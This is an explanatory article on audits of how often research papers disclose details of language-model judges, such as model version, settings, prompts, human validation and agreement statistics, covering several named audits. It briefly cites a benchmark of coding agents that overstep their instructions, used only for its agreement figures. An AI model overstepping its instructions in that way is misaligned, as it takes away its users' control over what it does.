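# Audits of how often published papers disclose their use of language-model judges

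## What a language-model judge is and what a paper can disclose about it

A language-model judge is a large language model (a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt) that researchers use to score, label or rank outputs, usually those of another model. Chat replies and summaries have no single correct wording that a program could check for, and human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers began using models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found language-model judges in under 1% of text-generation papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025.

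When a judge supplies the scores, a paper's results depend on it, so readers weighing those results need to know which model did the judging, what instructions it received and how often its verdicts matched those of people. Since 2024 several research groups have sampled published papers and counted how many report such details. These studies are audits, and each detail counted is a disclosure item.

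### From an answer to a reported score

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the item under evaluation, $C$ is the context around it (mostly a prompt template), $\oplus$ joins the two into one input, and $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the probability function of the language model, which generates the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$. Because the model draws its text from a probability distribution, the same item and the same prompt can produce a different verdict on a second run.

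The item being judged may be one answer, a pair of answers or a whole conversation, and how researchers present it matters. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation across two prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the earlier reply, so they put the full conversation in a single prompt. The prompt also sets the task, the criteria and the form of the verdict. In one template that Gu and colleagues reproduce, the model is told to rate a summary of a news article on four named dimensions, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Other prompts add definitions of the criteria, sample verdicts or a correct answer for comparison.

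The model then returns a verdict, which may be a number, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a selection from a longer list. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared. Scoring answers one at a time requires fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues expected these scores to shift more than pairwise choices if the judge model changes.

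Finally, researchers combine the verdicts into the figure that the paper reports. Zheng and colleagues' MT-bench test set has 80 questions with two turns each. GPT-4 scores each turn out of 10, and a system's MT-bench score is the average of the 160 scores. Pairwise verdicts are usually reported as a win rate, which requires further decisions. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped. They counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and a tie otherwise. Another team could assign the positions at random and get a different win rate from the same answers.

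### Judging and labelling

Researchers also use language models to label data, for example to sort interview passages into themes or mark posts as toxic. This works the same way as judging, and authors disagree about whether to call a model that labels data a judge. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. In its taxonomy, a judge rates or ranks artifacts on quality criteria such as code readability, while an annotator labels natural-language text.

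*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of papers on multilingual and low-resource settings, makes a similar distinction. It excludes papers in which a model labels text directly, for instance by rating its toxicity, because a judge's errors carry over into the conclusions about the system being tested. Yang and colleagues likewise count a model as a judge only when it assesses outputs that another model has generated.

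Other papers use the term more broadly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators, and describes its prompting methods as judge strategies. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) treat data labelling as one of three typical uses of a judge, alongside text summarization and safety alignment. The boundary between labelling and judging is also becoming harder to draw because, as Doğruöz and colleagues concede, a model's labels often end up in a benchmark that is then used to evaluate other models.

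An audit's choice between the broad and narrow meanings of "judge" determines which papers it counts. A paper that used GPT-4 to mark existing tweets as hateful would count under the broad meaning but not the narrow one. Some audits cover any use of a language model in research, so their percentages describe reporting about language models in general, not just judges.

### The disclosure items

The most basic thing a paper can disclose is the name of the model and its role. Many papers use several models, and readers need to know which one was the judge and which were being tested. Baltes and colleagues cite the paper on DevBench, a code-completion benchmark, as a good example. The paper reports that GPT-4o generated the test items, nine models took the test, and o3-mini scored the completions.

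A name alone seldom identifies a model. "GPT-4", for example, covers several releases, and the model version specifies the exact dated release. With the version, a reader can request the same model from the provider, or at least learn that the provider has withdrawn it. The date of access helps when the version is not enough, since providers also change commercial models without changing their identifiers. Baltes and colleagues give a sample statement for an imagined study that used the gpt-4 model, version 0125-Preview, through Microsoft's Azure service on 10 January 2025. For a model that researchers run on their own machines, a checksum (a short code computed from the model file) identifies the exact file, and a reader with suitable hardware can run the identical judge.

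A paper can also report the judge's settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is, and other parameters limit the length of the output or fix the random seed. The same sample statement lists a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) and a seed of 23487. Baltes and colleagues want authors to report default values as well, because defaults may change. With the settings, a reader can repeat the run under the same conditions and get an idea of how much the verdicts would vary, though even a full list does not guarantee identical output from a commercial service.

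The full prompt shows what the judge measured. Two papers may both report "helpfulness" scores even though one prompt defines the word in a paragraph and the other leaves the model to interpret it. The prompt also affects how well the judge performs. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. If the methods section only paraphrases the prompt, readers can guess at the criteria but cannot rerun the evaluation.

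A reader can assess the quality of the verdicts only if the paper also reports human validation, a comparison of the judge's verdicts with human labels on the same items. Validation in an earlier paper is a weak substitute. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human annotations. How well the models replicated the human labels varied with the property being evaluated, the annotators' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. The paper concluded that researchers should validate a model against human judgments before using it as an evaluator.

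The last thing a paper can disclose is uncertainty, which comes from at least two sources, the limited number of items and the judge's variation from run to run. If a judge matches the human label on 85 of 100 items, the usual 95% interval for the true rate extends about seven percentage points either way. With 1,000 items and the same match rate, it extends about two. Without an interval, or at least the number of items, a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two systems is larger than the noise. Doğruöz and colleagues include statistical confidence estimates for each language in their checklist for authors.

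*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, is a recent and much longer list of what authors should report. It has 45 questions on five cards, which run from the context of an evaluation to the check of its results. Question 32 covers the model's family, version, size, date of access and settings, question 35 the prompt, and question 36 the computation of the final score. Questions 38 and 40 cover how the authors evaluated the judge and whether they assessed the validity of its scores. No question is specifically about uncertainty, but the accompanying text recommends statistical analysis "if appropriate". Chehbouni and colleagues justify the list by pointing to gaps they see in existing papers, such as references to "ChatGPT" without a version, missing settings and incomplete prompts.

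### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Authors who validate a judge mostly report agreement, which is how often the judge and a human give the same label. Raw agreement, the plain percentage, depends heavily on what the authors count. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when Zheng and colleagues included ties and 85% of the time when they left ties out. Two judges voting at random would agree 33% of the time with ties and 50% without them, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and a reader who sees "85% agreement" in a later paper needs to know whether it includes ties.

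Raw agreement also rewards a judge for guessing the common label. Take 100 answers from a chatbot, of which human raters find 90 safe and 10 unsafe. A judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the humans 90% of the time and catches no unsafe answer at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, gives the standard formula:

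$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example, the humans label 90% of the answers "safe" and the judge labels 100% "safe", so $P_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so the numerator is zero and kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

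A different judge might flag ten answers as unsafe and be right about five of them. It would also agree with the humans on 90 answers, 85 safe and 5 unsafe, so the raw percentage cannot distinguish the two judges. But expected agreement falls to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and kappa rises to 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. The two measures also differ in published work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same dataset.

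Kappa can be misleading when one label is very rare. $P_e$ is then close to 1, and a few disagreements can push kappa to zero or lower even though the raters agree on nearly every item. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the judge Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one type of violation and −0.02 on another. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to the rarity of those violations. Because of this problem, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures.

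*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that correction for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are available. Its preferred measure averages the judge's accuracy on each class, so the judge that calls everything safe scores 50%. This assumes that the human labels are correct, which is a large assumption for a quality such as helpfulness. Readers learn most from both figures and the share of each label, but an audit that records only whether a paper "reports agreement" will count a bare percentage the same as the full set.

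### How an audit works

Auditors first choose which papers to examine. Yang and colleagues collected all 14,171 main-conference papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed the set to papers on text generation. Other auditors search titles and abstracts for keywords, which is quicker but misses papers that mention their judge only in the methods section. The choice of papers also determines the denominator for the audit's percentages. If 200 of 1,000 papers use a judge and 50 of those report human validation, the rate is 5% of all papers but 25% of the papers that use a judge.

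Next the auditors define their items as questions with a definite answer. They have to decide, for example, whether "GPT-4" counts as a version, and whether a prompt counts as disclosed when it is in an online code repository instead of the paper. Baltes and colleagues treat appendices as part of the paper and repositories as supplementary material, and they require the model version in the paper itself.

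Someone then has to code each paper, which means reading it and recording the answers. Doğruöz and colleagues did this by hand. Yang and colleagues automated it. They had three language models read each paper and answer four yes-or-no questions, including one about the use of a judge. They took the majority answer to each question and had another model check it against the full text.

The last step is to check the coding. In Yang and colleagues' project, eleven researchers coded 110 of the papers, with two assigned to each paper and a third resolving disagreements, and the team compared the models' answers with theirs. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), an audit in another field, two people and a language model coded the same 96 papers. The paper warns that coders can reach a high percentage of agreement just by agreeing that most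 papers lack a feature, and it uses a version of kappa for three raters as its main measure of agreement.

Even with perfect coding, an audit can count only what authors report, and they do not report everything they do. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that researchers often try several models and prompts, or test a judge for position bias, informally and without consistent documentation. Doğruöz and colleagues found that the papers in their survey did not always state the relevant information explicitly, so some of their coding relied on judgement. If an audit finds that 70% of papers report no human validation, the share of research teams that never compared their judge with human labels is probably lower, but the audit cannot show by how much.

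## Whether papers name the model version they used

The largest counts of how papers identify their models cover language models in general, not judges specifically. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed papers that tested ChatGPT during its first year. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) covered about 2,000 highly cited papers on language models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covered more than 18,000 evaluations in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the three, only de Wynter recorded whether a paper used a language model as an evaluator, and the question about versions still concerned the model being tested. None of the percentages below therefore measures how often papers identify their judge.

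### Papers on ChatGPT up to October 2023

Balloccu and colleagues set out to measure data contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the questions used to test it. OpenAI's policy allowed the company to train on text that people typed into the ChatGPT website, so a researcher who pasted a test set into the site may have given OpenAI the questions and sometimes the answers. To estimate how much data had leaked this way, the team had to check how each paper's researchers had accessed the model. They also recorded other details of each paper's reporting.

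They searched five databases, including Google Scholar and the ACL Anthology (an archive of language-processing papers), for terms such as "ChatGPT", "GPT-4" and "evaluation". The search covered the period from late November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to early October 2023. It included preprints, which authors post online before peer review, and work from outside computer science, such as medicine and psychology. They excluded 43 of the 255 papers they found because these contained no evaluation or were opinion pieces with minimal testing. Of the remaining 212, 70 had passed peer review and 142 were preprints.

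Of the 212 papers, 192 (91%) disclosed their prompts, but only 113 (53%) linked to a repository with data or code, excluding dead links and empty repositories. About half provided both, with similar shares among preprints (51%) and peer-reviewed papers (48%).

Balloccu and colleagues found version information much less often, in 29 of the peer-reviewed papers (40%) and 33 of the preprints (23%), or 62 of 212 (29%) overall. They counted papers that named the version used through the API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model, and papers that used the website and gave the dates of their experiments. Dates can narrow down the release but do not name it, so probably fewer than 29% of the papers named the exact release.

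Balloccu and colleagues attribute the low rates to the fact that regular model updates were still a fairly new idea in 2023. How researchers accessed the model may also have mattered. Ninety papers (42%) used the ChatGPT website, which was almost the only way to use the model before OpenAI opened the API on 1 March 2023, so the earliest papers had no API version to report.

Peer-reviewed papers named the model version more often than preprints did, by 18 percentage points. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely arise by chance. Reviewers may have asked for the version, or the published papers may have come from more careful teams or from fields with stricter reporting habits. However, the two groups reported prompts and repositories at about the same rates.

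Balloccu and colleagues did not count statistical tests, but they wrote that authors "almost never" performed any statistical analysis. Many papers scored ChatGPT on only 10 to 50 examples. If two systems each answer ten questions marked right or wrong, even a gap of 30 percentage points between them is not statistically significant.

Some of the 212 papers used ChatGPT as a judge. The team mentions works that gave it the correct answers and used it as an evaluation metric. But the team did not report on these papers separately, so the 40% and 23% figures describe the whole sample.

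### Highly cited papers up to June 2024

De Wynter asked more broadly whether research on language models follows the practices that conferences list as good science. De Wynter sampled works that cite OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 or its 2023 report on GPT-4, assuming that most of the literature cites one or the other. The sample combined the 1,000 most cited works for each from Google Scholar with another 2,000 that cite the GPT-3 paper from Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed work. The cut-off date was 10 June 2024. Removing duplicates left 3,914 texts, of which 2,054 were research papers with a language model as their main subject. Of these papers, 46% dated from the first half of 2024.

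The budget was too small for people to read that many papers, so de Wynter sent each one to GPT-4o with lists of questions to answer "y" or "n". For most questions about research practice, the model could also answer "na" if the question did not apply, for example because the authors had not run a language model. For every "y", it had to copy the first matching line. The paper gives the release of GPT-4o (2024-05-13), the temperature (zero), the output limit (256 tokens) and the wording of the prompts, in line with its own advice.

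One question was whether a paper contained "Versions of the LLM tested". The prompt included one worked example but did not define a version, so GPT-4o had to judge whether a name such as "GPT-4" or "Llama 2" was enough. The audit's table of criteria describes the same item even more loosely, as a declaration of "model versions (or API)".

The main percentages refer to the 57% of sampled papers that claimed a state-of-the-art result, meaning one better than any earlier method had achieved. Among those to which the question of model version applied, 73% named the version they used. About a quarter of the papers with state-of-the-art claims supported them with statistical tests, a smaller share than among papers without such claims, and the share fell between 2023 and 2024. De Wynter notes that an earlier review by van der Lee and colleagues found a similar figure, 23%.

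The true share of papers with a statistical test may be lower than a quarter, because the prompt gave "Pearson correlation" as an example of a significance test. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, and a paper can report one without testing its significance. GPT-4o could therefore have marked a paper as having a statistical test when it only reported the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores.

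#### The use of language models as evaluators

GPT-4o also had to list the kinds of evaluation in each paper: human, automatic (formulas that compare a text with a reference text) or language model. It was told to answer "LLM" if the authors used a language model "for labelling", which is a broad definition of a judge that includes models that annotate data.

Among papers with state-of-the-art claims, the use of language-model evaluators rose by 15% between 2023 and the first half of 2024. The paper describes changes over time in absolute percentages, so this seems to mean 15 percentage points. Very few papers relied on a language model alone, and most combined it with human raters or automatic metrics.

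De Wynter adds that papers with language-model evaluators were less likely than average to report their research protocols, a category that includes model versions and settings. They often omitted significance tests and did not account for randomness in the model's replies. This is the closest any of the three audits comes to a finding about judges, but it does not show whether those papers named the version of the judge itself.

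#### How accurate the labels were

De Wynter checked GPT-4o's labels against hand labels for a sample of papers, about 100 for most criteria. Accuracy averaged 91.9% across all 21 criteria but varied a good deal among them.

| Criterion | Accuracy (%) | 95% interval | Papers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 82.0 | ± 8.3 | 100 |
| Settings of the model | 86.0 | ± 7.5 | 100 |
| Allowance for randomness | 90.0 | ± 6.5 | 100 |
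| Statistical tests | 89.0 | ± 6.8 | 100 |
| Language-model evaluators | 88.5 | ± 7.0 | 96 |
| Human evaluators | 89.8 | ± 8.5 | 59 |
| Open data | 74.0 | ± 9.5 | 100 |
| Limitations section | 93.0 | ± 5.5 | 100 |

GPT-4o misjudged whether the paper named a model version in 18 of 100 papers, and only its judgments about open data were less accurate. The accuracy figure does not show whether it more often missed versions that were named or reported versions that were not. De Wynter observed that GPT-4o tended to overlook matching content, sometimes even when the paper used the exact words of the criterion, which would make the true share of papers with a version higher than 73%. It also deviated from the instructions, which could cause errors in either direction. Its explanations frequently included text about downloading the film *The Nun II* from Reddit.

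#### Conference checklists

Many conferences ask authors to fill in a checklist about their methods when they submit a paper. De Wynter concluded that these checklists help with some problems, based mainly on trends in limitations sections, which Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences have required since 2022. The share of papers with such a section rose by 40% between 2021 and 2022, and it held steady between 2023 and 2024 while several other good practices declined.

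The case for checklists in general is weaker than this suggests. De Wynter also took other criteria from conference checklists, including statistical tests, ethics sections and model versions, and the first two became less common between 2023 and 2024. A likely reason is that authors cannot skip a required section but can answer "no" to a checklist question and still submit. De Wynter also did not separate papers by venue, and concedes that a careful study would. Many papers in the sample may never have been submitted to an ACL conference, so the jump in 2022 fits the new rule but does not prove that the rule caused it.

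De Wynter recommends that venues enforce the declaration of prompts, settings and versions, but asks reviewers only to take statistical tests into account, because whether a test is appropriate depends on the study.

The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL's 2025 conference in July 2025, according to de Wynter's publication record, but the paper's counts end in June 2024. De Wynter tried to follow up on the counts a year after the cut-off but had to give up because the tools for collecting papers could no longer query Google Scholar.

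### Evaluations in applied fields from 2022 to 2026

Gringras and Salahshoor studied how outdated the models in published evaluations are. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. They then used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The audit focuses on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and groups the remaining papers together.

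The researchers could also obtain a machine-readable full text for 4,766 of these papers, about a quarter. Half of those 4,766 are in medicine, compared with 28% of the papers without a full text, and papers from 2023 and 2024 are overrepresented among them.

#### Rules for missing details

To work out how far behind a model was, Gringras and Salahshoor needed to know which model each paper had tested and when. Many papers did not say, so the researchers needed rules for filling the gaps. They had registered their plan, which means that they filed it publicly with a timestamp before posting the study, and several of the rules come from it:

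- If a paper tested several models, the one with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index represents the paper. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates this index from many benchmarks.
- If a paper said only "ChatGPT", they treated the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023.
- If a paper gave no date for its tests, they assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

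When they read the full texts, they also dated a plain family name such as "GPT-4" to the first release under that name.

These guesses have a large effect on the result. Under the registered rules, the median paper tested a model 10.45 index points behind the best one available at the time. That is roughly 30% more than the distance separating Claude Opus 4.5 from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median gap is 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. Interpreting "ChatGPT" according to the date lowers the median to 9.01. Gringras and Salahshoor found a gap under every assumption they tried, but its size depends heavily on details that authors could have given in one sentence.

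#### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

The most capable model was recorded as GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 (9%) and 185 of the 3,868 papers from the first months of 2026 (5%). Of these, only 174 from 2025 and 33 from 2026 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others said "ChatGPT" without a version, which the registered rule counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of them may well have tested a much newer model, since OpenAI has kept the name ChatGPT while replacing the models behind it.

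Subtracting the papers that named an old model leaves 636 from 2025 and 152 from 2026, so an unspecified "ChatGPT" was the best model in at most about 7% of the sampled papers from 2025 and 4% of those from 2026. These figures come from titles and abstracts, and some of the papers may give the version in the methods section. But the figures also exclude papers that tested both "ChatGPT" and a stronger, specifically named model, because each paper is classified by its strongest model.

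Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search captured about 60% of the relevant papers in two large subject areas. In a sample of the papers it missed, "ChatGPT" was more often the main model and "GPT-4" less often, so vague names may be more common than their main sample suggests.

#### Reporting of the model's configuration

In the full texts, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for six details of how the authors had set up the model:

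- the prompting strategy
- whether reasoning mode was on (in this mode, a model works through a problem before it answers)
- how much effort the model was set to spend on reasoning
- whether it could use tools such as web search
- whether it ran inside a larger program that managed its steps
- whether several models worked together

The model version is not among them, so *Frontier Lag* has no figure to set directly beside the 73% or the 23–40%.

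Prompting strategy was the detail papers reported most often, at 71.9%. This is a weaker requirement than giving the prompt, because a paper can describe its strategy without including the prompt itself. Reasoning mode was reported in 21.2% of the papers to which it applied (111 of 524), and the rate for tool use was 5.6%. Only 2.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated in their abstracts whether it was on.

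Very few papers reported every detail that applied to their model. The share by year of publication was:

| Year of publication | Papers reporting every applicable detail (%) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.60 |
| 2024 | 0.95 |
| 2025 | 1.20 |
| 2026 (first months) | 3.00 |

The rise is encouraging, but it is based on few papers, since only 36 of 3,052 met the standard over all years. The required details also depend on the model. Papers on 2026 models usually have a reasoning mode to report, which GPT-3.5 lacks, so later papers met the standard more often even though their list of details was longer. The standard is also strict, since a paper that omits one detail counts the same as a paper that gives none.

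Papers also rarely gave the date of testing, which Balloccu and colleagues had accepted as version information. Gringras and Salahshoor found a testing date in 877 of 4,757 papers (18.4%), not counting substitutes such as the date of submission. Medical papers gave a date in 28% of cases and coding papers in 5%. The rate showed no clear trend over the years.

#### Agreement between the human coders

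The two researchers also coded a sample of abstracts by hand, without seeing each other's answers. On the 177 papers that both included, they picked the same main model 72% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Their plan required them to stop and revise the procedure if kappa was below 0.80. They continued because the check they ran at the time gave 0.90, but that check measured only whether both coders had identified any model at all. They report this and now choose the main model by a mechanical rule, though they did not repeat the human check.

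Two specialists often could not agree from an abstract on which model a paper was about, partly because many papers test several models and do not present one as the main one. The agreement figures do not cover the six configuration details, so the yearly rates above depend on how well DeepSeek's model read the papers. The researchers added the full-text analysis after registering their plan and describe its results as secondary.

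### Why 73% and 23–40% can both be right

De Wynter's figure is roughly two to three times as high as those from Balloccu and colleagues, but the two audits covered different papers and defined "version" differently.

De Wynter sampled only the most cited papers in the field, whereas Balloccu and colleagues could include a small medical study in which researchers typed twenty exam questions into the ChatGPT website. The 73% also excludes papers that did not claim a state-of-the-art result and papers that GPT-4o marked "na".

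Some evidence suggests that selecting papers by citation count affects this item in particular. De Wynter tested whether the citation counts of papers with and without each feature could come from the same distribution. For version information, the test indicated that they did not. The rate among highly cited papers may therefore not hold for the rest of the literature, though the test does not show which group had more citations.

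The definitions would also tend to make de Wynter's disclosure rate higher. All the papers that Balloccu and colleagues reviewed tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and those names alone do not identify a release. De Wynter's sample covered papers on any language model, and the name of a downloadable model often identifies it fairly well, as "Llama 2 70B" does. If a paper compared "Llama 2 70B" with "GPT-4" and said nothing more about either, GPT-4o could reasonably have answered "y" to the question about versions, while Balloccu and colleagues were looking for the API version of GPT-4 or the dates of the experiments. Conversely, a paper that gave only the dates on which its authors used the ChatGPT website counted for Balloccu and colleagues, but GPT-4o might have found no version in it.

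The two audits also cover different periods. The earlier review ended in October 2023, when many authors had only recently gained access to the API, while almost half of the papers in de Wynter's audit are from 2024. Neither audit applied the other's definition to its own papers, so how much of the gap each difference explains is unknown.

Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 papers published in leading medical journals between November 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 50.9% gave the date when the model was queried. Ko and colleagues also found the exact prompt in 49.1% of papers, far below the 91% that Balloccu and colleagues found for prompts. The 50.9% for dates is well above the 18.4% in *Frontier Lag*. Gringras and Salahshoor expect this difference because their own sample includes journals of every rank.

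None of these percentages measures how many papers give the exact dated release of every model they used. Under that stricter definition, the figure for the highly cited papers would probably be lower than 73%, because "GPT-4" alone would no longer count. This is not certain, because GPT-4o tends to overlook versions and may have undercounted the papers that name them.

### What these counts imply about judges

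Papers that are imprecise about the version of the model they test are probably no more precise about the version of the judge, since the tested model is the subject of the paper and usually has its own section, while the judge may get a single sentence. De Wynter's observation that papers with language-model evaluators reported fewer of their protocols is consistent with this. The evidence gives little reason to assume that a paper identifies its judge precisely.

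The share of papers that name the version of their judge could be higher than the early figures on ChatGPT. Many researchers in that sample typed their questions into a website. Researchers who use a judge often need thousands of verdicts and run it through an API, where they have to enter a model identifier in their code. That makes the version easy to report, although the identifier may be a general one that the provider later points to a newer release.

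A reader also can't apply the 73% to the papers that used a judge. A paper may list exact versions for the five models it tested and then say only that "GPT-4" scored the answers. GPT-4o could reasonably have marked such a paper as giving its versions, even though nobody could tell which release produced the scores. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge a similar gap in their own audit, which did not track the choice of judge, although they list it among the things that can affect a model's measured performance.

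The counts of statistical tests have the same limitation. Suppose a judge prefers system A to system B on 120 of 200 questions. A paper that reports a test of whether 120 is significantly more than half counts as having a statistical test. But that test doesn't account for the judge's variation from run to run or any bias towards system A, so a paper can meet this criterion without reporting how reliable its judge is.

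## Human checks of judges in 3,334 text-generation papers

Yang and colleagues provide counts of judges, which the audits of model versions lack. They studied how researchers use automatic metrics, judges and human raters to evaluate generated text. For papers that used both a judge and human raters, they also recorded whether the researchers compared the two. Their percentages on human validation therefore describe reporting about judges, not about language models in general.

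The paper first appeared in January 2026 as *Order in the Evaluation Court*. Yang and colleagues had retitled it by 27 May, and in October they published it in the proceedings of EMNLP, one of the conferences they examined. Both titles refer to the same audit, so separate citations of them count as one piece of evidence.

### From 14,171 papers to 3,334

The papers come from the conferences ACL, EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), NAACL (the meeting of the ACL's North American chapter) and INLG (the International Natural Language Generation Conference). Three openly available language models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, read the text of each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the paper dealt with text generation, and whether its authors evaluated the generated text with automatic metrics, with a judge, and with human raters.

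For every "yes", the models had to copy a supporting passage. If they found a judge, they also listed its name, the method (such as pairwise comparison) and the criteria it scored. A fourth model then checked the majority answers against the full paper and could correct them. It was instructed to make a change only if it was confident, and to omit a minor detail rather than include a wrong one. The lists of judge names and criteria are therefore more likely to have gaps than false entries.

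The pipeline counted judges only in the narrow sense, which excludes data labelling but includes models that score their own outputs. Similarly, it counted human evaluation only when people assessed the generated outputs, so a paper did not qualify if people were hired only to write or collect data.

The three models gave somewhat different totals:

| Source of the answer | Papers with a judge (%) | Papers with human evaluation (%) |
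|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.7 | 34.4 |
| Majority vote | 15.9 | 28.3 |
| After the fourth model's corrections | 14.0 | 26.5 |

Qwen3-235B found human evaluation in noticeably more papers than the other two models did, but the majority vote removed most of that difference. The last step lowered both figures a little more, perhaps partly because the fourth model did not count some of the papers as text generation.

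After the corrections, 8,019 papers (56.6%) dealt with text generation. Between 2020 and 2025, the share rose from 38% to 69% at ACL and from 39% to 76% at EMNLP. Yang and colleagues then filtered these papers down to the 3,334 they analysed. The filter apparently removed papers on the kinds of tasks listed in an appendix, such as text classification, speech recognition, maths problem solving and instruction following.

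The filter limits what the audit can show about judges in general. If the 14.0% refers to all 14,171 papers, as the figure for text generation does, about 2,000 papers used a judge, and the final set contains 679 of them, roughly a third. Zheng and colleagues also built MT-bench for a purpose close to instruction following, so the audit may leave out much of the research in which judges are most common.

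### Checks on the extraction

The three models agreed best on the two main questions here, whether a paper used a judge and whether it used human evaluation. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.80 for judge use and 0.81 for human evaluation, compared with 0.71 for text generation and 0.69 for automatic metrics. Each model matched the corrected answer on judge use about 95% of the time, but this is less informative because most papers use no judge.

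The models could still have made the same mistakes, because they all worked from the same converted text, and the conversion from PDF lost tables. Papers often report the correlation between a judge and human raters in a table. If the prose did not also mention it, the models would miss it and undercount human validation.

The team checked the pipeline by hand on samples of 110, 120 and 90 papers. Eleven researchers coded the 110 papers in full. They received only papers that the models had already classified as text generation, so the sample could reveal papers wrongly included but not papers wrongly left out. People graded the extracted details on a scale from 1 (mismatch) to 3 (match). Yang and colleagues concede that this scale does not distinguish missing items from invented ones, a distinction needed to correct the counts for error.

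They also found it hard to separate judges from automatic metrics. Some metrics are trained neural models that output a score, and the pipeline may have recorded a few of these as judges. The human coders did not always agree on such cases. Metrics recorded as judges may explain some of the early entries. The pipeline recorded one judge model at EMNLP 2020, four in 2021 and 23 in 2022, when few researchers were yet prompting a chat model to grade text.

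### More judges, fewer human raters

The share of text-generation papers that used a language-model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

In a regression by Yang and colleagues, papers with a judge were more likely to report human evaluation than papers without one, which counts against the idea that researchers are replacing people with judges. The raw counts show the same pattern. Of the 679 papers with a judge, 433 (64%) also had human evaluation. In the whole set, 1,711 papers had it, which leaves 1,278 of the 2,655 papers without a judge (48%).

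The paper uses a likelihood ratio to measure such associations between, for example, a task and a metric:

$$LR(A \to B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B \mid \neg A)}$$

For two features of a paper, $A$ and $B$, the ratio is the share of papers with $A$ that also have $B$, divided by the share of papers without $A$ that have $B$. A value of 1 means no association. If $A$ is the use of a judge and $B$ is human evaluation, the counts above give 0.64/0.48, or about 1.3.

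The decline in human evaluation and the positive association are compatible if the decline happened mainly in papers without a judge. A rough calculation for 2025 suggests that it did. If 64% of that year's judge papers had human raters, as in the full period, then papers with both a judge and human raters account for about 29 of the 43 percentage points for human evaluation. The other 14 points come from the 54% of papers without a judge, so only about a quarter of those papers had human evaluation, compared with 48% over all years. On this estimate, many of the papers that now lack human raters also lack a judge, and rely on automatic metrics or don't evaluate the text. But the 64% may not hold for 2025, and a lower rate would raise the estimate for papers without a judge.

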